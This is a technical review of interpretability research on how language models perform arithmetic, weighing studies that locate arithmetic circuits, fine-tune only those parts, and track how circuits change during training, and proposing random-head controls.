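Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) established the approach for this work in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*. They mainly studied LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. For addition, they generated 10,000 sentences from 36 templates, ranging from "3 + 5 =" to short stories about apples, and used those that the model completed correctly. LLaMA2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so the model predicts a single digit for each prompt. For example, the correct next digit after "42 plus 34 is equal to 7" is 6.

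The heads were located by path patching, using counterfactual prompts that keep the numbers but remove the calculation, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to 7". The effect of patching each head was measured as the relative change in the correct digit's logit. Patching head 22 in layer 12 lowered the logit by 14.0%. Fewer than 5% of the heads lowered it by more than 5% when patched, and most of these are in layers 12 to 17.

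Some of these heads attend mainly to the two numbers and others to the operator. Both prompts contain the same numbers, so these heads must output something different when there is a calculation to do. The MLPs before layer 17 had almost no effect on the logit, but many later ones changed it by around 10%. Their outputs also moved closer to the vector for the right answer, which fits the division of labour found in other models.

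Zhang and colleagues then knocked out the heads by mean ablation. Accuracy on their own prompts fell by around 70%, while knocking out randomly chosen heads changed it by no more than about 2%. On SVAMP, a set of short word problems, accuracy fell from 34.7% to 11.8%, a relative drop of 66%. On the humanities questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell only from 42.9% to 42.6%.

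This is good evidence that the model needs these heads for arithmetic and doesn't need them for every task. It is weaker evidence that they serve only arithmetic, because few humanities questions depend on numbers. A harder test would be a task in which the model only has to find a number in the text, like the one Stolfo and colleagues used.

### Training 32 of 1,024 heads

In the last part of the study, the researchers trained only the 32 heads with the largest effects and kept everything else fixed. These heads have 67 million parameters, about 1% of the model. The training examples were word problems from GSM8K, AddSub, SingleEq and SVAMP. For comparison, they trained the whole model on the same examples with the same settings. They also tested both versions on MMLU and CSQA, a general question-answering test.

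| Test | Before training | Whole model trained | 32 heads trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.6% | 24.6% | 27.4% |
| AddSub | 30.5% | 53.7% | 50.6% |
| SingleEq | 65.4% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| SVAMP | 34.7% | 50.3% | 55.8% |
| MMLU | 46.0% | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| CSQA | 59.8% | 54.0% | 59.6% |

Training the 32 heads did better than training the whole model on three of the four mathematical tests, and it avoided the loss of more than five points that full training caused on the general tests. It was also more than three times as fast. The pattern was the same for LLaMA2-13B, where training 32 heads raised GSM8K accuracy from 28.7% to 46.3% and training the whole model raised it to 44.6%.

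They also varied how many heads they trained in the smaller model, and added the MLPs with the largest effects.

| Parts trained | Parameters (millions) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads | 17 | 25.4% | 45.1% |
| 16 heads | 33 | 26.5% | 45.8% |
| 32 heads | 67 | 27.4% | 46.4% |
| 48 heads | 101 | 27.4% | 46.4% |
| 64 heads | 134 | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| 32 heads and 1 MLP | 202 | 27.5% | 46.0% |
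| 32 heads and 2 MLPs | 338 | 27.7% | 45.7% |
| 32 heads and 3 MLPs | 473 | 28.0% | 45.2% |
| 32 heads and 6 MLPs | 879 | 28.2% | 44.9% |
| 32 heads and all 32 MLPs | 4,396 | 29.2% | 43.9% |

Fine-tuning eight heads gains 10.8 points, compared with 12.8 for 32 heads, and going beyond 32 adds nothing. Most of the other differences between neighbouring rows are too small to interpret, because GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and a score near 27% therefore has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

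The last row casts doubt on the comparison with full training. That run trained about two thirds of the model's parameters, yet scored 4.6 points higher on GSM8K than the run that trained all of them. Either training the other 992 heads and the embeddings does harm, or the shared settings suited full training badly. Both runs used the same learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters, and the best rate for 32 heads may be too high for a whole model. With the partial method, the researchers also scaled up the gradients in each layer, by more when they trained fewer of its heads. Full training with its own best settings might have scored higher and caused less forgetting.

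### Other reasons for the gain

If training other heads would have produced as large a gain, the gain from training these heads doesn't show that they do arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues compared the located heads with random ones in their knockout experiments, but they don't report training 32 random heads in either the main text or the appendices. Their results therefore don't show how much of the 12.8-point gain came from choosing the right heads.

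The training examples make the gain harder to interpret. To solve a GSM8K problem, a model has to understand a story, choose the operations and usually write out several steps, as well as calculate. Zhang and colleagues' results show that different heads contribute to these abilities. When they repeated the search on GSM8K, six of the ten most important heads were the same as on their arithmetic prompts. The other four attend mainly to text, such as the unit "GB" or a full stop. Knocking out only those four reduced accuracy by 26% on GSM8K but by 2% on the arithmetic prompts. Knocking out the six shared heads reduced it by 52% on GSM8K and 56% on the arithmetic prompts.

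Higher accuracy on word problems could therefore come from better reading or from learning the format of solutions in these collections. Format alone can matter a good deal. Polyakov and colleagues found that a single worked example raised accuracy mainly by showing what kind of answer to give. Testing the models on bare sums before and after training would help separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models only on word problems and general questions.

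The paper's account of the mechanism assigns the calculating to the later MLPs, which stayed fixed while the 32 heads were trained. If that account is right, the heads can have improved the answers only by giving those MLPs better input, for example by picking out the right numbers from a story. Training all the MLPs as well added just 1.8 points. So the model may have improved with little change in its ability to calculate.

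The stable MMLU score is also inconclusive, because fine-tuning 1% of the parameters leaves most of the model unchanged, whichever parameters are chosen. Fine-tuning random heads might have preserved general abilities just as well.

### Successful edits outside the located parts

Research on editing facts gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared where GPT-J seems to store a fact with where researchers can most easily change it. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Paris" in "Paris is in France", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original MLP outputs in five adjacent layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. To edit the fact, they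 changed the weights of one MLP so that the model would give a chosen false answer.

Across 652 facts, a large tracing effect in a layer did not mean that an edit there would work better. At layer 6, where the standard editing method makes its changes, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

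Part of the reason may be that there was little variance to explain within most layers. The average edit achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible change in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. But they also fine-tuned one MLP or five adjacent ones and tried several other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

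In their view, causal tracing shows which parts of the model carry the information in normal use, while editing shows where an intervention can change the output, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong about where the information is. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a change in one layer may override what other layers contribute. For arithmetic, this means that a head that did little before could be easy to train into usefulness, and that a head the model depends on could be a poor place to make improvements.

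Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, come closer to providing the missing control. They tried to make Alpaca-7B, which like LLaMA2-7B has 1,024 heads, answer questions more truthfully. They selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, edited them in two ways, and compared the results with those from editing 16 sets of 16 random heads.

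One kind of edit added a vector to each head's output, calculated from the difference between the head's average activations on true and false answers. With these edits, the located heads did much better than the random ones, many of which had no noticeable effect. For the other kind, Wang and Veitch used training to find the most effective edit to the chosen heads. Trained edits to the located heads worked about as well as trained edits to all the heads, but so did those to many of the random sets. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were enough to match training across all the heads, and none of the five had stood out in the original search.

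The knockout experiment of Zhang and colleagues showed a clear difference between located and random heads, as the simple edits did. Their fine-tuning resembles the trained edits, for which that difference largely disappeared. The effect of a knockout depends on what a head already does, whereas training can give the head a new function.

Truthfulness may be easier to improve than arithmetic. A model that already encodes the correct answers may only need to become more cautious in general, and many heads could produce that change, but the answer to a sum depends on the particular numbers. How much this difference supports Zhang and colleagues' case depends on what LLaMA2-7B learned from their fine-tuning. If it mainly learned to write out solutions in a better form, tuning almost any set of heads might have worked too.

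### Extra capacity in selected layers

One arithmetic study, Wang and colleagues' work on circuits during fine-tuning, does include a random control. They trained Pythia-1.4B to answer problems such as additions and subtractions directly, without writing out steps, so their task is much closer to pure calculation than a GSM8K problem is.

CircuitLoRA is a form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves an existing weight matrix *W* fixed and adds a trainable product *BA* to it. If *W* has 2,048 rows and columns, *B* can have 2,048 rows and 8 columns, and *A* can have 8 rows and 2,048 columns. The shared dimension, here 8, is the rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. CircuitLoRA uses a rank of 32 in five of the model's 24 layers and a rank of 8 in the others. The five are the layers where edge scores changed most between a circuit found before an initial round of fine-tuning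 and one found after it. The control, RandomLoRA, uses the higher rank in five random layers, so it has the same number of trainable parameters.

| Task | Before training | LoRA, rank 16 everywhere | Random layers | Circuit layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract, up to 100 | 46.9% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 96.9% |
| Add or subtract, up to 300 | 18.3% | 78.4% | 77.5% | 82.7% |
| Add or subtract, up to 500 | 9.9% | 68.3% | 63.7% | 70.6% |
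| Multiply or divide | 39.8% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Continue a number sequence | 15.7% | 83.4% | 81.7% | 92.2% |
| Two steps, such as (61 − 45) × 45 | 0.9% | 61.1% | 62.3% | 67.2% |

The scores are averages over five runs. Adding capacity to the circuit layers gave higher scores than adding it to random layers on every task, sometimes by a wide margin. On sums up to 300, adding it to random layers didn't improve on the 78.3% from using a rank of 8 everywhere. It therefore seems to matter which layers get the extra capacity.

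The learning rates complicate this comparison. For addition and subtraction, Wang and colleagues trained the circuit layers at 0.0004 or 0.0005 and the other layers at 0.0003. They do not state which rate they used for the random layers. The circuit layers' advantage was largest on sequences (10.5 points), where their rate was twice that of the other layers, and smallest on multiplication and division (half a point), where their rate was lower. Scores for multiplication and division were already near 100%, which may be why there was little to gain, but where the circuit layers had a higher rate, it could explain part of their lead.

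Even with equal rates, the result would be about where training makes the largest changes, which need not be where the original model calculates. Every layer also received some training, so the experiment doesn't show that the five selected layers are enough. Because the changes to the circuits were mostly in the middle of the network, a fairer control would use five other middle layers instead of five from anywhere in the model.

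### Learning rates that depend on causal effects

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, chose a gentler method that doesn't require a cut-off between important and unimportant parts. They studied expressions with several operations, such as (523 − 54) + 172, and used EAP-IG to estimate a causal effect $s_g$ for each head and MLP. Their method, causal-effect-driven fine-tuning, then sets the learning rate for component *g* to

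$$\eta_g=\eta_0\,\frac{s_g-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}.$$

The learning rate ranges from zero for the component with the lowest effect to the full rate $\eta_0$ for the one with the highest. Because effects can be negative, a component with no effect may still train. If the effects ran from −2 to 8, for example, it would train at a fifth of the full rate.

The training experiments used only single-digit numbers, including for intermediate and final results. Small models were trained on expressions with two or three operations and tested on longer ones. With four operations, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 45% right before training, 77% after full training and 86% with the new method. With seven operations, it got 15%, 22% and 33%. Zhang and colleagues' method, which trains only selected parts of the model, gave 82% with four operations and 24% with seven. The new method also beat full training in four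 other small models.

Li and colleagues conclude that the components they found determine how robustly the model can reason. Their test on longer expressions is a strength, because a model couldn't do well on it just by memorising the training expressions. But they didn't try randomly shuffling the learning rates among the components, so the benefit could come from training some parts quickly and most parts slowly, regardless of which parts they are.

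A generally lower learning rate doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Dividing the full-training rate by five lowered accuracy on four operations from 77% to 73%. Doubling the original rate cut full training's accuracy to 12%, about what guessing a digit would give, while the paper's method still reached 69%. Its rule for assigning rates evidently makes training less sensitive to a rate that is too high, but assigning the rates at random might do the same.

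The formula may also distinguish less between components than it appears to. In the larger Qwen model whose effects they plotted, some effects in the first layer were too large for the scale. If the small models are similar, one or two early components would set $s_{\max}$, and nearly all the others would get almost the same low rate. The method would then mostly train the start of the network faster than the rest.

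### The same training with and without a mask

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, trained models with and without restricting the changes to located parts. They used GSM-Symbolic, which has 100 word-problem templates, each in 50 versions with different details. For a given problem, they collected a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model, then looked for the word that led to the wrong answer. To find it, they had the model finish longer and longer beginnings of the incorrect solution until its final answer became wrong.

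In one example, a class has 38 girls and 29 boys, and some children are absent. The model correctly writes "6 girls were absent, but". If the next word is "the", it reaches the right answer, but if the next word is "no", it concludes that no boys were absent and gets the problem wrong.

The researchers then learned a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 for each component, and multiplied the component's output by $1+m_i$. They chose the mask to minimise

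$$-(\text{logit}_{\text{right word}}-\text{logit}_{\text{wrong word}})+\lambda\sum_i m_i,$$

where a larger λ gives a smaller selection. This finds parts whose amplification favours the right word. It is a different test from ablation, because doubling a part's output may help even if the model could do without that part. Finally, they trained the selected parts for up to 50 steps to prefer the right word. As a control, they ran the same training without the mask, so that any component could change. They also compared both with LoRA on ordinary solutions.

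| Model | Before training | Share of parts in mask | Gain with mask | Gain without mask | Gain with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | 0.17% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

The gains with and without the mask differ by at most 1.2 percentage points. The mask gives the larger gain in two models and the smaller gain in the other two, and scores varied by 0.5 to 1.5 points between runs. So training a very small part of each model can produce almost all of the improvement, but the improvement doesn't come from selecting that part. The examples matter more. When the researchers used the first word at which two solutions differed, the gain with a mask in Gemma 2 9B was only 4.1 points. In Gemma 2 2B, the gain was 9.1 points without a mask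 and 2.9 with one, so the mask removed most of the gain in that model.

Prakash and colleagues did not train a random mask of the same size, so it remains unclear whether the selected 0.17% of Gemma 2 9B works better than a random selection would. The mask contained 649 MLP neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 449 between runs, but accuracy varied by only 1.5 points, so quite different selections apparently worked about equally well.

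Their results also show that light training on a few hundred examples often preserves general abilities, whether or not it is limited to the located parts. With the better examples, models trained with and without the mask both lost at most 0.6 points on any of four general tests. With the simpler examples, the mask helped in one case. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.4 points on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, with the mask and 4.0 without it.

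The word "arithmetic" describes these circuits poorly. The researchers found that most of the models' mistakes were failures of logic, like the one about the absent boys, rather than miscalculations. The test problems also came from the same templates as the training problems, so a model could gain accuracy by learning how to read a particular story without getting better at addition or subtraction.

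### Controls that would settle the question

The most useful missing experiment is to train random sets of 32 heads in LLaMA2-7B. Each set should take the same number of heads from each layer as the located set does, since Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer matters far more than the tracing effect. The researchers should also tune the learning rate equally thoroughly for every set. If the located heads were no better than random ones, they would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random sets. At the speed that Zhang and colleagues report, training one set for two passes through GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems would take about five minutes on their eight GPUs.

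Random sets will sometimes include important heads, so another control should use the 32 heads with the smallest effects, again matched by layer. If training these improves the model as much as training the located heads, the size of a head's effect before training does not predict how much training it helps. Training sets of heads with intermediate effects would show whether the gain rises steadily with effect size, as Li and colleagues assume in their choice of learning rates.

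Researchers could also divide the 992 heads outside the located set into 31 groups of 32 and train each group separately. This would show whether the located heads are the best place to train or one of many good ones. Training all 992 together while keeping the located heads fixed would show whether the model can improve without changing the heads it already uses. For MLPs, the same controls need sets of neurons or layers with equal numbers of parameters, because a single MLP in this model has about twice as many parameters as 32 heads.

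After each run, the researchers should repeat the search and the knockouts on the trained model. Suppose they train 32 heads that had almost no effect, and these heads now have large effects on bare sums. Training has then given the heads a new role, so the gain is weak evidence of how the original model calculated. If the old heads still have the largest effects and knocking them out still ruins the answers, the trained heads probably improve the old heads' input or help with another part of the problem.

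Researchers should also test each trained model's calculation and reading separately. They could test calculation with bare sums. To test reading, they could ask the model for the expression that solves a word problem, such as "12 + 53", and evaluate it with a calculator. If training the located heads improved only the expressions, it would have helped the model understand the problems but not do the arithmetic.

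## How training changes arithmetic circuits

Searching for a circuit again after training shows whether the model still uses the same parts. The components, the edges between them and the function they perform can change separately. For example, the head that copies 68 may start to feed different MLPs, which changes the edges but not the components. The copying may also move to another head, so that the same function is performed by a different component.

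### Edges and components during fine-tuning

In the study that introduced CircuitLoRA, Wang and colleagues also tracked how circuits changed as they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five tasks: adding and subtracting, multiplying and dividing, continuing a number sequence, finding a least common multiple, and evaluating a linear function. They used EAP-IG to select the top 5% of edges before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints (saved copies of the model) during it. At each checkpoint, they counted the components and edges that had entered or left the circuit since the previous one. They calculated separate change rates for components and edges by averaging each count over all pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and dividing by the number of components or edges in the initial circuit.

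On addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples, edges changed at two to three times the rate of components. There were fewer changes as training went on and accuracy rose. Edges also changed more than components under full fine-tuning and in two larger models, GPT-Neo 2.7B and OPT 6.7B.

When the researchers compared only the strongest edges before and after training, they found most new components in the middle and later layers and most edge changes in the middle layers. The early layers hardly changed. This is roughly what one would expect if the early layers already represent the numbers and the model mainly has to learn how to combine them.

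The higher rate for edges is weaker evidence of rewiring than it seems. Pythia-1.4B has 408 heads and MLPs, and 5% of its edges comes to at least 4,000, or about ten for each component. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does, so even replacing edges at random would change more edges than components. An edge may also drop out because its score has fallen just below the cut-off, even though its effect has barely changed. The decline in changes is also ambiguous, because the weights may move less later in training.

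### Faithful circuits in a model that is usually wrong

Wang and colleagues found highly faithful circuits even before fine-tuning. Among the five main tasks, faithfulness was lowest for addition and subtraction with numbers up to 100, at 77.52%, and the model got 46.9% of those problems right. The circuits for the other four tasks scored above 80%, although the model continued only 15.7% of the sequences correctly and found only 18.8% of the least common multiples. With numbers up to 300, the model's accuracy on addition and subtraction was 18.3%, but the circuit's faithfulness was still above 70%.

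These scores show that the circuits match the model, whether or not the model can do the task. Suppose the model answers "84 - 27 =" by picking a number near 60. A circuit that does the same is faithful, even though neither can subtract.

To check that the early circuits were more than noise, the researchers compared the model with a randomly initialised network. They altered 10% to 90% of the prompts, for example by changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, then searched for circuits again and measured how many edges the old and new circuits shared. The circuits were much more stable in the pretrained model than in the random network, and the same was true after fine-tuning. Pretraining has evidently given the model parts that respond consistently to such prompts, but these could be parts that recognise numbers or predict that a number comes next. The comparison measured only stability, so it doesn't show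 how faithful a circuit in a random network would be.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) write in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are generally not meaningful. Results from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also suggest that a circuit can be consistent across prompts even when the model performs the task poorly. In OLMo-2-1B, the same components recurred across prompts most consistently in the first 32 billion tokens of training. For addition, this consistency then fell to between 7% and 19% for most of the remaining training, but accuracy jumped from 2% to 37% only in the final phase, after about four trillion tokens.

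Both views can be right, because a circuit for a model's guesses still explains the model's behaviour, even though it isn't a circuit for addition. When the model is fine-tuned on sequences, the first circuit mostly produces wrong answers and the last mostly produces right ones, so one would expect their edges to differ even if the model had no mechanism for the task before fine-tuning. Searching for circuits only on prompts that the model gets right both before and after training would be a better test of whether an existing mechanism changed.

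### Strengthening a circuit that already works

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* reports much more continuity. The researchers compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions on a task that involved saying which object is in which of seven boxes. Two of these versions, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were fine-tuned on arithmetic expressions, which raised their accuracy on the task from 66% to 82%. The study therefore shows how arithmetic training affected the models' ability to track objects, not their arithmetic.

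The researchers found a circuit of 72 heads in the original model, then kept the same heads in the tuned models and ablated the others. With only these heads, Goat got 73% right and FLoat got 72%, more than the whole original model, while random sets of heads gave about 1%. New searches in the two tuned models found larger circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72.

The circuit's function also stayed the same. In the original model, some heads compute the position of the right object in the list, others pass this position on, and a last group fetches the object. Swapping activations between prompts showed that both the corresponding heads and the added heads in the tuned models did the same jobs.

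To find out what had improved, the researchers ran the original model but replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from a tuned model on the same prompt. Replacing the outputs of the heads that fetch the object made the original model do as well as the tuned one, but those outputs already point to the answer. Replacing the outputs of the heads that pass on the position helped less, but it is better evidence that training improved a step inside the old mechanism, because those outputs carry a position and not yet the answer.

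Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to how accurate the models were before training. Llama-7B already answered two thirds of the box questions correctly, so training could strengthen a mechanism that already worked. Pythia-1.4B got most of its problems wrong and had much more to learn. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differ in that one compared heads and the other edges, and only Wang and colleagues trained the model on the task they tested. The two studies' findings on components are also more similar than their conclusions suggest, since most of the original components survived training in both.

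Wang and colleagues' tasks could provide a cleaner test. Before training, Pythia-1.4B was much better at sums with small numbers than at sums with large ones. If starting accuracy explains how much circuits change, they should change less on the easier sums, provided the number of training steps and the learning rate are the same for both.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares the residual stream across successive checkpoints of a model, in an early, a middle and a late layer, at the points where the model writes out a carry. According to the paper, the changes are compatible with later training reusing existing mechanisms, but are not strong evidence for it.

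### Heuristic neurons during pretraining

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so it can't show how the arithmetic mechanism first formed. Nikankin and colleagues studied this in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They examined the model every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint that did arithmetic well, to the last at step 143,000.

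At each checkpoint, they labelled the neurons by heuristic and measured what share of the final model's heuristic neurons already had the same label. This share rose gradually, but the neurons in common with the final model already accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed to performance at that stage. The others seem to have mattered less and faded as training continued.

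To test whether the model had relied on some other method earlier in training, the researchers repeated their ablation of the neurons whose heuristics fit a prompt. Ablating 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. The model therefore needed heuristic neurons throughout training, and the researchers found no sign of a competing mechanism.

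However, by step 23,000, the first checkpoint in the study, the model had already trained on about 48 billion of its 300 billion tokens and could do arithmetic well. It might have used another method earlier, perhaps memorised answers to common sums, and stopped using it by then. The best place to look for such a method would be checkpoints where accuracy is just beginning to rise.

Tigges and colleagues followed smaller Pythia models from the start of training to see how they learned to complete a range of years. The models learned the task soon after training on about two billion tokens. Around the same time, they developed successor heads, which attend to an item such as "11" and favour the next one, "12". This behaviour later weakened without a drop in task performance. The remaining heads may have gained more influence on the output, or other components may have taken over. In either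 case, a circuit identified at one checkpoint would be an inaccurate guide to which heads matter at another.

### New heads after training on mathematics

Later training can also add heads to a circuit. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, to compare Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after several kinds of training. The original circuit had 56 heads. Supervised training on written solutions added 34, and a version trained on solutions by the larger model DeepSeek-R1 had 32 new ones. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem several times and training favours its better attempts, added only 19 or 20.

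About half of the heads added by supervised training were in the circuit after 100 steps, and most then stayed. During reinforcement learning, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning leaves some of a model's parameters unchanged even when all of them can be updated, which is consistent with it adding fewer heads. But Park and colleagues' main runs used a learning rate 40 times lower for reinforcement learning than for supervised training, which could explain part of the difference. In the weaker Llama 3.2 1B, reinforcement learning also added many heads.

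A head counts as new if it is in the later circuit but not the earlier one, so a new head may not have a new function. The search compared the opening words of two solutions, such as "To determine the" from the original model and "Okay, so I have this problem" from the trained one. For each model, the normal prompt was its own opening and the counterfactual was the other model's. Some of the new heads may therefore reflect a change of style, and perhaps few of them have anything to do with calculation.

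Park and colleagues tested the heads by zeroing the outputs of five to ten at a time in the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The table shows accuracy on AIME and on the easier American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

| Heads set to zero | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 66.2% | 40.0% | 81.9% |
| New after training | 26.6% | 59.0% | 53.3% | 78.3% |
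| Only in the original circuit | 30.0% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 83.1% |
| From a circuit for factual questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

In the smaller model, removing the new heads did some harm, but on AMC, removing heads that had supposedly left the circuit did more harm. In the larger model, removing the new heads raised the AIME score. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is a single problem. In a pilot test with mean ablation, removing either the new heads or the old ones lowered the smaller model's AMC score from about 60% to about 50%. These results don't show that the new heads are more important than the old ones.

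Zeroing about ten of the heads from supervised training brought every score close to zero, which makes these heads look more important. But the paper compares these scores with the original model's, so the researchers may have ablated the heads in that model. If they did, the heads that training seemed to add were already essential before training.

### Retraining a model for diffusion

The largest reported changes come from retraining a model to produce text in a different way. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied two models that other researchers had retrained to fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Such a model can use text on both sides of a gap.

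Two of their four tasks involve numbers. Greater-than uses years, and in Countdown the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as writing "6 * (8 - 4)" to make 24 from 4, 6 and 8. For each task, they used 500 problems that both the original and the retrained model solved, so both circuits were for right answers. In each model, they kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores and calculated the average layer of the components those edges connect, weighted by the scores.

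| Original and retrained model | Task | Edges in common (approx.) | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dream | Countdown | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, DiffuLLaMA | Countdown | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dream | Greater-than | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, DiffuLLaMA | Greater-than | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |

On Countdown, the important components moved from the middle of the network to the early layers in both pairs. Zeroing selected components in layers 2 to 8 of a retrained model cut accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while zeroing the same number of random or later components left it at 89.4%. The early components clearly matter on these problems, which must be easier than average, since neither retrained model solves even half of the full set.

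The change on the greater-than task was smaller. Kong and colleagues suggest that retraining preserves mechanisms for tasks that need only the preceding text, and reorganises those for tasks where every choice has to fit the whole answer. The depths are better evidence for this than the shared edges, because the LLaMA pair shares few edges on either task. Kong and colleagues also stress that 1,000 edges are not a complete circuit, and that the data and the method of generating text changed along with the training objective.

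Countdown also involves searching for the right expression as much as calculating, so the shift may not be in the parts of the circuit that add or multiply. The answer to "226 - 68 =" depends only on the text before it, as in the greater-than task. If Kong and colleagues' explanation is right, training should therefore change the circuit for such problems less than the one for Countdown, but they did not test plain arithmetic.
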